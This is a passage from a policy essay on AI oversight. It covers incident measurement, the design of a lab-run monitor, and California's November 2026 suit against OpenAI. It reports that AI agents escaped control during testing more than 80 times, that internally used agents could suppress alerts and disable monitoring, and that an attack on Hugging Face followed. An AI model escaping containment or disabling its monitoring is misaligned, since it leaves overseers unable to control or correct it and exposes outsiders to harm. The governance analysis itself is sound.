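Principles for shared responsibility exist, but they aren't binding. The Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles launched on 4 December with executives from several AI companies present, state that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The National reports that their backers don't intend them to shape regulation. The principles would also divide responsibility between a lab and the businesses that use its models, so they would give Google no reason to worry about OpenAI's safety. The labs could create that reason by setting up a mutual insurer that compensates outsiders for damage by any member's models. The lab at fault should pay a large first share, because otherwise it would be taking risks with its competitors' money.

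The third missing condition, a stable measure of safety, may take the longest to create. Everyone in the control room notices an unplanned reactor shutdown, and engineers count shutdowns the same way each year. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because federal law made factories report emissions, and they thought a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many other industries. AI incidents are much harder to count. If a lab reports 20 incidents one year and 80 the next, its models may have become more dangerous, or its staff may have started looking for incidents more thoroughly.

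A monitor that rewarded low counts of problems would encourage labs to look for fewer of them. INPO partly avoids this by sending experienced people to judge how a plant is run, but two honest teams could grade the same AI lab differently, and a lab facing a serious penalty would point that out. Until better measures exist, the heaviest penalties should depend on facts that supervisors can establish clearly, such as whether the monitoring was on, whether a report was late, or whether somebody lied to an inspector.

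### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in the San Francisco Superior Court. The case shows that a public authority can take a lab to court even if the lab has not agreed to anything. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that it tested them under strict control. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

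The suit claims that OpenAI's conduct was unfair or deceptive under the state's Unfair Competition Law, and that its testing is a public nuisance, a very old legal idea that covers activities harmful to a community. Neither law mentions AI. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight other states used similar consumer laws to sue OpenAI on 14 October over ChatGPT's effects on children and other vulnerable users. A private monitor can enforce only the rules that labs have accepted, but a state can apply a general law to a danger that the protocol's drafters did not foresee.

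The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. If OpenAI lost and disobeyed the order, it could be held in contempt of court. OpenAI could leave SAFA by resigning its membership, but it could not escape a court order that way.

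The state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The complaint names two OpenAI entities and cites more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI, by its own account, lost control of agents during testing. If each of 80 occasions counted as one violation, the two entities would owe $400,000 in total, a negligible sum for OpenAI. But California courts can count violations in other ways. In 2022 an appeals court upheld penalties of $302m against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each misleading communication. The size of any penalty against OpenAI therefore depends heavily on whether a judge counts incidents, public statements or the people who read them.

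California's legal powers have not yet given it a clear picture of what happens inside OpenAI. Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena in the autumn. According to a CyberScoop passage quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), his complaint says OpenAI responded with "a smattering of publicly available information, self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. It points to the technical report and the independent report it published, and says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has found. If the case continues, the state can ask the court to order OpenAI to produce documents and its staff to testify under oath. That could take many months, whereas a METR researcher working inside Anthropic can ask a colleague the same day.

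The suit could also make labs more secretive. The Associated Press reports that Bonta cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A state should be able to use what a company admits, but some lawyers at other labs will now advise their clients to look for fewer incidents or describe them more vaguely. Nuclear operators accepted INPO's frank reports partly because the public could not read them.

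A monitor could reduce this conflict by telling labs in advance what it will pass on. It might keep a promptly reported fault private while the lab repairs it, but automatically refer a case to the authorities if a lab lied to supervisors, missed an agreed repair deadline or continued a dangerous activity after a warning. These referrals should not need a board vote, since the labs' representatives would lobby against them every time. The labs would also have to agree beforehand that the monitor may hand over its evidence, because otherwise the authorities would have to subpoena it themselves.

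No court had ruled on California's claims by early December 2026. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reported on 22 November that Bonta had defended the suit in his weekly newsletter. No later step in the case is publicly known.
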